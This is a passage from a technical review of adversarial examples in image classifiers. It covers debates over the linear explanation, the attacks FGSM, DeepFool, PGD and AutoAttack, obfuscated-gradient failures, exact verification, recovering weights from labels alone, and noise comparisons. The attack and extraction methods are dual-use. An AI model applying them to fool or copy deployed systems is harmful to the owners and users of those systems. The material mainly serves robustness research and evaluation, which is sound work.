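| Deep Boltzmann machine | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% |

Without an attack, the logistic regression model got only 1.6% of the 3s and 7s wrong. Softmax regression is the linear classifier for more than two classes. The deep Boltzmann machine also learns what digits look like in general, but the experiment found that this gave it little protection. Averaging twelve networks would cancel out adversarial examples if they were quirks of single networks, but it didn't help much either.

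The deep networks also had higher average confidence in their wrong answers: 97.6% for the single maxout network and 96.6% for the convolutional one, compared with 79.3% for softmax regression.

The MNIST budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, and a viewer can easily see the change. Goodfellow and his co-authors defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and that people still read the altered digits without difficulty. They rescaled the CIFAR-10 pixel values to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so their budget of 0.1 can't be compared directly with today's usual 8/255. The famous example of an invisible change, a panda that a network called GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon, used ε = 0.007 on an ImageNet photograph, which is about one level of an 8-bit image file on GoogLeNet's own scale. That example covers only one picture, so it doesn't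 give an error rate.

### What success in one step shows

FGSM would usually fail if the loss changed unpredictably within the allowed perturbation size, because the gradient at the original image would then poorly predict the loss at the end of the step. Its success therefore counts against the view that adversarial examples occur in rare, scattered pockets, especially since random noise of the same size does much less harm. Goodfellow and his co-authors presented FGSM's success as evidence for their explanation.

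Still, a wrong label is a crude measure of linearity. In the two-input example, a step of 0.3 turns the first unit off partway, so the network computes f = −0.5 where the linear formula predicts −0.7. The attack succeeds anyway, so the label alone doesn't show the error. FGSM only needs the step to raise the loss enough to change the label, which can also happen with many curved functions.

Salvatore and colleagues object that attacks with many small steps beat attacks with one large step, which points to local nonlinearity. If the score were exactly linear, an attack would gain nothing by recomputing the gradient at each step. But this objection doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the initial slope and how much from later corrections.

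Simon-Gabriel and his colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 that shared one design but differed in the kind or amount of protection used in training. Some were trained with a penalty on large input gradients, and others on images perturbed by one-step or many-step attacks. They then tested all the networks with a many-step attack and found that vulnerability depended almost entirely on the average size of a network's input gradients, whatever the training method. Penalising the gradient gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as training on many-step attacks. They concluded that vulnerability depends largely on the slope at the original image. However, their perturbation budget was only 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255, and a network can be nearly linear over the shorter distance but bend over the longer one.

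### Whether larger images are more vulnerable

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) rejected the linear explanation. Their first objection was that w·x grows with the number of pixels just as the change εmn does, if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution. The ratio between them then stays constant, so a large image is no easier to attack than a small one.

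Tanay and Griffin tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s with linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. They trained one on the original 28 × 28 digits and another on the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200, with a little noise added to both sets. Each had an error rate of 2.7%. Making the machines misclassify 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, even though the large images have fifty times as many dimensions.

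The best reply, from Simon-Gabriel and his colleagues, corrects the arithmetic on both sides. They point out that networks normally start training with random weights whose typical size shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which keeps the scores from growing with the number of inputs. If m shrinks this way, εmn grows as √n rather than n, but w·x stays about the same size, so their ratio also grows as √n. By this rule, an ImageNet photograph is about 14 times as exposed as an MNIST digit.

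They proved a version of the rule for ReLU networks with random weights and then tested for it in trained ones. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of weights at each size. Accuracy didn't depend on image size. The average of ‖g‖₁ grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability grew with it. Adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size and, when strong enough, removed it.

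Both experiments enlarged images without adding information, yet they gave opposite results, and the way the classifiers learned probably explains much of the difference. Suppose each pixel is replaced with four identical copies. A linear classifier can give each copy a quarter of the old weight, which leaves every score and ‖w‖₁ unchanged, so it is no more vulnerable than before. It can also add extra weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1 to the four copies. These cancel on every genuine image because the copies are equal, but an attacker can change the copies in different directions so that all four extra weights move the score the same way. A support vector machine is trained with a penalty on large weights, which favours the even split. A network starts with random, uneven weights. If its first layer is fully connected, ordinary training shifts the weights of all four copies by the same amount,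 so the unevenness remains unless something else removes it.

Images with more pixels usually also have more detail, which copying doesn't add. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank large photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks, each at a single size, on three tasks: recognising vegetable seeds, recognising dishes of food, and identifying which of ten AI image generators had made a picture. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly.

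Going from 64 to 400 pixels a side multiplies n by 39, so the √n rule predicts that this squared change should fall 39-fold. For the most robust network at each size, it fell about 6-fold on food and more than 20-fold on the image generators. For an ordinary ResNet-50, it fell about 8-fold and 130-fold, respectively. The change fell with size, as Goodfellow predicted, but the rate varies too much between tasks for √n to be a law of trained networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether high-dimensional geometry or the design of the networks is responsible.

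### Linear classifiers that resist attack

Tanay and Griffin also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 pixel image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class separated the classes perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. An attacker who follows those weights has to turn the whole right half mid-grey before the label changes, at which point a person would also be unsure of the class. This requires changing each pixel in the right half by 0.5, however many pixels the image has.

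The black-and-white task refutes the 2014 paper's claim that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces "is sufficient to cause adversarial examples", but not its weaker claim that a linear model *can* have them if its input has enough dimensions.

The black-and-white task is unusually easy. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi and Fawzi (2015) proved an upper limit on the robustness of linear classifiers that depends on how distinguishable the classes are. When the classes are hard to tell apart in this sense, no linear classifier is robust, even if it is accurate. In a simple version of the limit, for two equally common classes, the average Euclidean distance from an image to a flat boundary, counting misclassified images as negative, is at most half the distance between the average images of the two classes. The average images in the black-and-white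 task differ by 1 at each of 5,000 pixels, so they are about 71 apart, and the classifier attains the maximum of about 35. Photographs of two breeds of dog would have much more similar averages, so the limit would be much lower.

The repaired claim is that linearity causes adversarial examples when the task is too hard for a linear classifier to solve with a wide margin. This claim is less simple than the original, because predicting vulnerability now requires knowing about the data as well as the classifier.

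Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, read the linear explanation as predicting that all linear classifiers have adversarial examples and that the problem gets worse as dimension increases. They write that Tanay and Griffin showed both predictions to be wrong. This is fair for the first prediction, but the case against the second rests on one pair of support vector machines, which is weak evidence against the later results from trained networks.

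### Perturbations that look different

Tanay and Griffin's remaining objection was about how the perturbations look. The one that fooled GoogLeNet was invisible and, when magnified, resembled random noise. Those that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are easy to see and look roughly like an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted from it. Adding something like a 7 to a 3 unsurprisingly confuses a simple classifier, and Tanay and Griffin doubted that this could explain why an invisible perturbation fooled GoogLeNet.

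Karpathy had already produced invisible perturbations for a linear classifier. He shrank 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to 64 × 64 pixels and trained softmax regression on them, with different penalties on large weights. With a strong penalty, the weights were smooth and the altered pictures looked noticeably different from the originals. A very weak penalty gave noisy weights and virtually indistinguishable pictures, which the classifier assigned to the wrong class with 100% confidence. This answers the objection only in part, because classifiers this inaccurate aren't a good model for GoogLeNet. The best was right just 3.0% of the time, and the one with the invisible perturbations 2.8%.

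Tanay and Griffin's own experiments provide better evidence. They whitened the MNIST digits, rescaling them so that every independent direction of variation had the same variance, and then trained a linear support vector machine. Its test error was only 1.5%, but perturbations with a length of around 10⁻¹⁸ could fool it. This is an extreme case caused partly by rounding errors, and random changes would make the classifier fail too. But it shows that an accurate linear classifier can fail on invisible changes, so we can't tell whether a classifier is linear from how a perturbation looks.

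### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin offered a different explanation, which also works for flat boundaries. Real images occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. Training determines where the decision boundary crosses that sheet, but constrains the boundary much less outside it. If the boundary tilts so that it lies close to the sheet, every real image is near the boundary, though the classifier still labels them correctly.

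For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 0) in one class and (−1, 0) in the other. The weight vector (1, 0) gives scores of 1 and −1, and each input is at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The weight vector (1, 10) gives the same scores, because the second coordinate is always zero, but the distance to the boundary falls to 1/√101, or about 0.1. The classifier now responds strongly to the second coordinate, which never varies in the data but which an attacker can change.

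In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) altered the weight vector w of a classifier of 3s and 7s. They chose a direction u along which the digit images don't vary, using the border of the image, where there is never any ink, and replaced w with w + ku. As k increased from 0 to 100, the test error stayed at 2.0% while the perturbation needed to fool the classifier shrank.

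Tilting the boundary can change very few labels even if the data vary slightly in the direction of the tilt. Suppose the data are normally distributed, with a variance a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tanay and Griffin calculate that tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle towards the low-variance direction changes only 0.2% of the labels.

They measured the tilt by comparing each classifier with the simplest alternative, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is nearest. The strength of the adversarial examples is roughly the angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors. Some tilt improves accuracy, but any tilt beyond that of the most accurate classifier strengthens the adversarial examples without improving accuracy. They attribute this excess tilt to overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training data.

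They could produce this kind of tilt deliberately. In the black-and-white task, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can label better than chance. A support vector machine's boundary tilted by only 3° when it was allowed to mislabel some training images, but by 87° when it had to label them all correctly. In the second case, barely visible, noise-like perturbations fooled it. On MNIST, weakening the penalty on large weights increased the tilt from 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting, and weakening the penalty further made the perturbations smaller and noisier.

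Boundary tilting conflicts with the dot-product argument less than Tanay and Griffin suggest. To reach a linear classifier's decision boundary, an attacker must be able to change each pixel by at least |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁. Tilting raises the denominator while leaving the numerator almost unchanged on real images, but the attack still works by adding up many small changes. Goodfellow and his co-authors explained how these changes accumulate, and Tanay and Griffin explained why some linear classifiers have a much larger ‖w‖₁ than others.

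Their extension of the argument to deep networks is a conjecture, as Goodfellow's was. They supposed that overfitting tilts the curved boundaries of deep networks in a similar way, but admitted they didn't know how to regularise such networks well enough to prevent it. Tanay and colleagues later showed that the mechanism can operate in a deep network. They altered the first layer of a four-layer network for reading house numbers so that it responded strongly to directions in which the training images hardly vary. Accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the network became extremely vulnerable to faint, noise-like perturbations. Because they made this change deliberately, the result doesn't show that ordinary training has the same effect.

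Measurements by Simon-Gabriel and his colleagues give mixed support to the idea that overfitting makes networks vulnerable. As training went on, the input gradients of their networks shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, as one would expect if the networks were fitting chance patterns in the training data. The loss on test images also began to rise. But test accuracy kept improving while the networks became more vulnerable, so if overfitting makes deep networks vulnerable, it is a kind that doesn't show up in test accuracy. In Tanay and Griffin's MNIST experiment, by contrast, the excess tilt came with more test errors.

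## How gradient attacks work across many linear regions

An attacker can use a single gradient to calculate the smallest perturbation that changes a network's classification, as long as that perturbation stays inside one linear region. If it crosses into another region, the calculation may be wrong because the gradient can differ there. Practical attacks therefore recompute the gradient as they update the perturbation, and slower methods search the regions exhaustively.

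### The nearest boundary inside one region

Let f be the logit of the network's current class minus the logit of a rival class, and let w be the gradient of f at the image x. Inside the linear region containing x, f(x + δ) = f(x) + w·δ exactly, so the two classes tie on the hyperplane w·δ = −f(x). In the Euclidean norm, the shortest perturbation that reaches this hyperplane is parallel to w and has length |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. In the max norm, the distance is |f(x)|/‖w‖₁, as for linear classifiers. With several rival classes, the attacker repeats the calculation for each and takes the smallest distance.

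At the point (1, 0.5) in the two-input network, f is 0.5 and w is (1, 3), which gives the distances to the decision boundary found earlier, 0.158 in the Euclidean norm and 0.125 in the max norm. The region's nearest edge is farther away in both norms, at 0.354 and 0.25, so 0.158 and 0.125 are the true minimum distances.

Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, turned this check into a certificate, a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label. They calculate the distance from the input to the edge where each unit would switch, and to each rival class's boundary. The smallest of these distances is the certified distance, because within it the network follows one formula that gives the same label.

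This certificate takes little computation, but it can greatly understate the safe distance. At the point (1, 0.9) in the two-input network, the nearest region edge is 0.071 away and the nearest point where f reaches zero is 0.538 away. The certificate guarantees only the first distance. A real classifier has thousands of units, and a single unit close to switching is enough to make the certified distance tiny.

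### Past the edge

The earlier step of 0.3 from (1, 0.5) took f to −0.5 instead of the predicted −0.7. The formula is exact for the first 0.25 of the step, which brings f to −0.5. Then the first unit turns off, and in the new region f = x₂ − x₁. The step lowers both inputs equally, so its last 0.05 leaves f unchanged.

With the same budget of 0.3 in the max norm, the attacker could have reached a lower value of f. The lowest value within that distance of the starting point is −0.6, at (0.8, 0.2), which is on the edge. To find this point, the attacker has to notice that the gradient has changed.

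### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, proposed applying the one-region formula repeatedly:

1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current image.
2. For each rival class, calculate how far away the boundary would be if the network were linear.
3. Move the image exactly as far as the nearest of these predicted boundaries.
4. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise, go back to the first step.

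The total perturbation is the sum of the moves, which DeepFool finally enlarges by 2% to push the image over the boundary.

Suppose again that f is the logit for "pig" and that the logit for "airliner" is always 1. At (0.6, 0.55), both units are on and f is 0.25, so the label is "airliner". The gradient is (1, 3), and the formula gives a predicted boundary 0.237 away, at (0.675, 0.775). The second unit turns off on the way, so f reaches only 0.9. DeepFool computes the new gradient, (2, 2), and moves on to (0.7, 0.8), where f is 1. The total perturbation has length 0.269.

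The nearest boundary point is the corner at (0.75, 0.75), which is 0.25 away. DeepFool misses it because it never revises its first step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to find the minimum, though they believe it usually comes close.

DeepFool typically needed fewer than three rounds on the networks tested. For GoogLeNet, its average perturbation was 0.19% of the image's Euclidean length, compared with 4.7% for FGSM. This comparison overstates DeepFool's advantage, because FGSM had to use one ε for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, and its sign step is inefficient in the Euclidean norm. In the max norm, FGSM's perturbations were two to three times as large as DeepFool's on the four smaller networks. The search used earlier by Szegedy and colleagues found perturbations about as small as DeepFool's, but on one CIFAR-10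 network it took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool.

This fast convergence is evidence for the second claim about linearity, at least over very short distances. If the network's slope changed sharply on the way to the boundary, steps based on the tangent would keep missing it. But an ordinary perturbation budget lets an attacker move the input much further than DeepFool needs to.

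### Projected gradient descent

DeepFool looks for the shortest route to a wrong label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a fixed budget and tries to make the loss as high as possible within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test of a defence, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. Each step is

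xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(gₜ)),

where gₜ is the gradient of the loss at the current image xₜ and α is the step size. The projection Π enforces the budget. In the max norm, it takes any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original and sets it back to the limit. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker can run it many times from different points.

This example uses PGD to lower f on the two-input network, with ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1. For simplicity, PGD starts from the original point.

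| Step | Input | f | Gradient of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | (1, 3) |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.1 | (1, 3) |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.3) | −0.3 | (1, 3) |
| 3 | (0.7, 0.2) | −0.5 | (−1, 1) |
| 4 | (0.8, 0.2) | −0.6 | (−1, 1) |
| 5 | (0.9, 0.2) | −0.5 | (1, 3) |

After three steps, PGD reaches the point where FGSM would have finished. The gradient there is different, and PGD raises x₁ again, reaching the lowest value available. It would also have lowered x₂ to 0.1, but the projection returns it to 0.2. From then on, PGD moves back and forth across the edge because its steps are too long to settle there.

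Salvatore and colleagues objected to the linear explanation but left open how much the extra steps add. The accuracies that Mądry and colleagues measured on two adversarially trained networks give some idea of the amount.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Strongest PGD tried | 45.8% | 89.3% |

A single step along the initial slope caused about three quarters of the total loss in accuracy on CIFAR-10, but only a third on MNIST, where the perturbation budget was much larger. These networks were trained against PGD, however, so the proportions may not hold for networks trained without it.

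Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many separate maxima, with perturbations nearly perpendicular to each other. If the loss were linear, every run would have ended in the same corner of the allowed box. Some perturbations even pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which would be harmless if the loss were linear.

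Yet nearly all the maxima were about equally high. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network resistant to PGD would resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that a few isolated, much higher maxima could exist.

### Zero and misleading gradients

Inside a region the logits are affine, so their second derivatives are zero. The cross-entropy loss has nonzero second derivatives because of softmax, but these depend only on the current probabilities and the same matrix A. The attacker therefore can't use derivatives at the image, of any order, to work out where the next edge is or how steep the network is beyond it.

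A correct gradient can therefore be useless to an attack. At the point (0.4, 0.5), both units of the two-input network are off, so the "pig" logit is 0 and its gradient is (0, 0). FGSM doesn't move the point, even though raising both inputs by slightly more than 0.3 would change the label from "airliner" to "pig". A random start helps because about a third of the points within that budget have the first unit on, and the gradient there leads towards "pig".

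Gradients can also vanish because computers round numbers. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 leaves its predicted labels the same. But logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 2,000, 1,000 and 0, and ordinary computer arithmetic then rounds the top class's probability to exactly 1 and the others to exactly 0. If the top class is correct, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is zero, so PGD has no direction in which to move the input.

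Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly all the entries of the network's input gradients were zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective. A version of PGD with cross-entropy and no rescaling left the network with 79.67% accuracy, close to its 81.30% on unaltered images. Other attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.22%.

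Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common such false robustness was. They examined nine defences from a single conference, ICLR 2018, and found that seven relied on gradients that attackers couldn't use. The problem took three forms, each with its own remedy:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, for example because the defence first passes the image through a filter that has no useful derivative. If the filter changes the image only slightly, the attacker can run it normally but pretend, when computing the gradient, that it does nothing.
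- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random changes to the image or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as a loop that repeatedly cleans up the image. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables so as to avoid differentiating through the loop.

With these techniques, Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy to 9% or less for six of the seven defences and to 55% for the seventh. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on unusable gradients, and the version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy.

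Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

- One-step attacks work better than many-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks.
- An attacker with an unlimited budget still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't make attacks more successful.

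Researchers began to treat a defence as sound if it showed none of these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list doesn't cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that a researcher can run without choosing any settings. An image counts as correctly labelled only if the network still labels it correctly under all four attacks.

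Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, starting at 2ε. At set checkpoints, they halve the step and restart from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. This would stop the hopping in the example above.

One of the two uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. It is based on the gap between the correct logit and the highest other logit, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct logit is 2 and the others are 1 and 0, this ratio is 0.5, and it stays 0.5 when all three logits are multiplied by 1,000.

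The third attack, FAB, is closer to DeepFool because it uses linear approximations of the decision boundary to look for the smallest perturbation. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes to the input and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so misleading gradients don't affect it.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 networks from recent papers on defences. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. In the most extreme case, a CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack and 0% against the whole suite. The cross-entropy attack's failure to find adversarial examples therefore did not show that the network had none nearby.

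The public leaderboard RobustBench adopted AutoAttack as its test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covered more than 120 defences by then. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as the minimum test for a new defence.

### Searching every region

An exact search can prove that no adversarial example exists, and piecewise linearity is what makes it possible. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, treat each ReLU as an on/off choice. Suppose a unit's input z must lie between l and u for every perturbation within the budget, where l is negative and u is positive. The unit's output y then has to satisfy

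y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a),

where a is either 0 or 1. Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal z, so these conditions reproduce the ReLU exactly. The other layers are already linear, apart from max-pooling, which needs similar on/off choices.

A standard solver can now search for an image within the budget that gets a wrong label. It first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but may allow outputs the network can't produce. If this looser problem has no solution, no adversarial example exists within the budget. Otherwise, the solver fixes some of the a values at 0 or 1 and tries again, ruling out whole groups of activation patterns where it can. Given enough time, it either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. The same method can find the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

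The number of on/off patterns to check depends on the budget ε. Around the point (1, 0.5) in the two-input network, the inputs to both units range from 0.1 to 0.9 when ε is 0.2, so both units must be on and the problem is linear. When ε is 0.3, the inputs range from −0.1 to 1.1, so both units are undecided and there are up to four patterns to check.

In the worst case, the work doubles with every undecided unit. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, note that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. But Tjeng and colleagues found that only a minority of the units in their networks were undecided. They compared two MNIST networks with the same design, each with 4,804 units, at a max-norm budget of 0.1. The first, trained to minimise a provable upper limit on its worst-case loss, averaged 121 undecided units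 per image and took an average of 3.5 seconds to check. The second, trained on PGD examples, averaged 546 undecided units and took 136 seconds. A third network had ten times as many units but averaged only 312 undecided ones, and took 46 seconds.

The largest network in the study had 107,496 units and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the solver ran out of time on 0.31% of the images. But this network had been trained to be easy to verify, and it mislabelled 73% of the test images even without an attack. The result is therefore weak evidence that exact search can handle an accurate classifier of the same size.

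Faster methods give looser guarantees because they calculate a set that contains every output the perturbed images can produce, along with some they can't. If no output in this set gives a wrong label, the image is safe; otherwise the result is inconclusive. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best distance certified this way was less than half the true minimum in the max norm. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) describes this trade-off between speed and precision as unresolved, because exact methods may take exponential time and scalable methods may give loose certificates.

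### How close gradient attacks come to the minimum

Exact search can measure how many adversarial examples a gradient attack misses. Tjeng and colleagues did this for four MNIST networks with the same design, each trained and tested at a different perturbation budget. The table gives the share of test images each network got wrong, and the exact figures are proven for every image.

| Budget (max norm) | No attack | PGD | Exact |
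|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

PGD missed very few adversarial examples at the smallest budget, but at the largest it missed them for nearly 10% of the test images. One would expect this gap if gradients become less useful as an attack crosses more edges, although the networks also differed in their training. PGD was most likely to fail when the smallest adversarial perturbation was barely within the budget.

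Carlini and colleagues compared perturbation sizes instead of error rates. They trained an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, chose ten digit images, and tried to make the network classify each one as each of the other nine digits. For each of the 90 cases, they ran Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack, which looks for a small perturbation by balancing its size against the gap between logits. They then used an exact solver, Reluplex, to find the true minimum by repeatedly narrowing the range in which it could lie. Even on this small network, Reluplex finished only 38 of the 90 max-norm searches. In those 38, the gradient attack's perturbations averaged 0.042, and the true minimum averaged 0.038.

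The attack did worse in many individual cases, where the smallest perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the one it had found. In the worst cases, the gradient initially led away from the best solution. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the image slightly in the right direction, the attack found the minimum, but random first moves helped little. This is a reason for caution about the 100,000 restarts of Mądry and colleagues, because many runs can reach maxima of similar height and still miss a higher one.

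Exact search also gave a check on adversarial training that doesn't depend on any particular attack. In the 35 cases where the search finished for both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, the average size of the smallest adversarial perturbation rose from 0.039 to 0.165, though the smallest perturbation shrank in seven of those cases.

Carlini and colleagues wondered whether the adversarially trained network was easier to verify because it made less use of its ReLUs' nonlinearity. They counted the units that switched on or off between each original digit and its adversarial version, and found no significant difference between the two networks. But the adversarially trained network's perturbations were about four times as large, so it had fewer switches per unit of distance. That would make it closer to linear than the other network for perturbations of a given size, unless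 each of its switches changed the gradient more.

For some larger networks, attacks and proofs together confine the robust accuracy to a narrow range. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network whose designers had proved that it kept at least 93.32% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are 0.64 percentage points apart.

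### Recovering weights from the edges

An attacker can also use the edges between regions to learn the network's weights. At a first-layer edge, the gradient changes in a direction proportional to one unit's weights. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, explain that an attacker who sees only the labels can still detect such edges, because the decision boundary bends there. Once the attacker knows the first layer, the second layer's edges become straight when expressed in terms of the first layer's outputs, so the attacker can continue layer by layer. Researchers began this work in 2020 with access to the logits. By September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo had extracted small trained networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, from labels alone, as they report in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using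 Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). Their copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of random inputs. The method assumes fully connected layers and very precise arithmetic, and some deep units switch so rarely that finding their edges directly could take exponentially more queries as depth grows. Where the method works, a black-box attacker can compute the input gradients used by every attack in this section except Square Attack and exact search.

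## Experiments comparing adversarial perturbations with random noise

If a network is nearly linear, a chosen perturbation should do far more damage than random noise of the same size. In a linear score with n weights of magnitude m, noise that randomly raises or lowers each pixel by ε moves the score by εm per pixel, up or down with equal chance. Most of these changes cancel, so the total change has a standard deviation of εm√n. An attacker can choose the signs so that all the changes add up, which moves the score by εmn, or √n times as much.

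This ratio is 28 for an MNIST digit, 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 388 for an ImageNet photograph. In the earlier ImageNet example, the attack moved the score by 1.05, while noise of the same size would typically move it by about 0.003. Noise would have to change each pixel by about 1.1, more than the whole range from black to white, to have even a 1% chance of closing a gap of 1 between two logits.

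Real weights differ in size, so noise moves the score by about ε‖w‖₂ and the attack moves it by ε‖w‖₁. The ratio of the attack's effect to the noise's is about 0.8√n if the weights follow a normal distribution, and only 1 if a single pixel has a nonzero weight. The Euclidean norm gives a simpler comparison, because a step along w changes the score √n times as much as a typical random step of the same length, whatever the weights are. Most of the experiments below use that norm.

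The linear explanation and the pocket theory both predict that random noise will have weak effects. In the pocket theory, this is because noise would rarely land in a pocket. The two theories differ in how quickly the damage should grow as the noise gets stronger, or as an attacker gets more freedom to choose the direction.

### Noise added to images

Szegedy and colleagues made the first comparison on three small MNIST networks. They measured the size of a perturbation by its root-mean-square change per pixel, which for noise is the standard deviation. The table gives the share of test digits that each network misclassified.

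| Network | Unaltered | Noise, 0.06 | Adversarial, about 0.06 | Noise, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0% | 2.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Second | 2.1% | 2.6% | 100% | 2.8% |
| Third | 2.1% | 2.4% | 100% | 2.7% |

The 100% figures were guaranteed because the search made each perturbation large enough to fool the network. The size of these perturbations is more informative, since random noise of the same size added at most half a percentage point to the error rate. Even with noise at a standard deviation of 1, when a person can hardly read the digits, accuracy was 51%. These three networks used sigmoid units, so they are not piecewise linear.

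In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test on convolutional networks with leaky ReLUs. They trained a separate network to tell apart each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and a set of German traffic signs. For each image, they followed the gradient in a straight line and recorded the shortest step that changed the label. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations at each of several multiples of that length and counted how many images changed label at least once. They also tested two standard ImageNet networks at the largest multiple.

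| Test images | 2 times as long | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | – | – | 1.4% |

(The figures for the first three datasets are medians over several pairs of classes.)

Even the last column exaggerates the effect of noise, because it counts an image if just one of 2,000 trials changed the label. Noise ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation changed the label in 83 of the 2,000 trials for one photograph of a cat, and in 4 trials for one of an aeroplane.

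Sutton and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem about flat boundaries. If an image lies at distance d from a flat boundary, and noise moves it to a random point within a larger distance r, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

½(1 − d²/r²)^(n/2).

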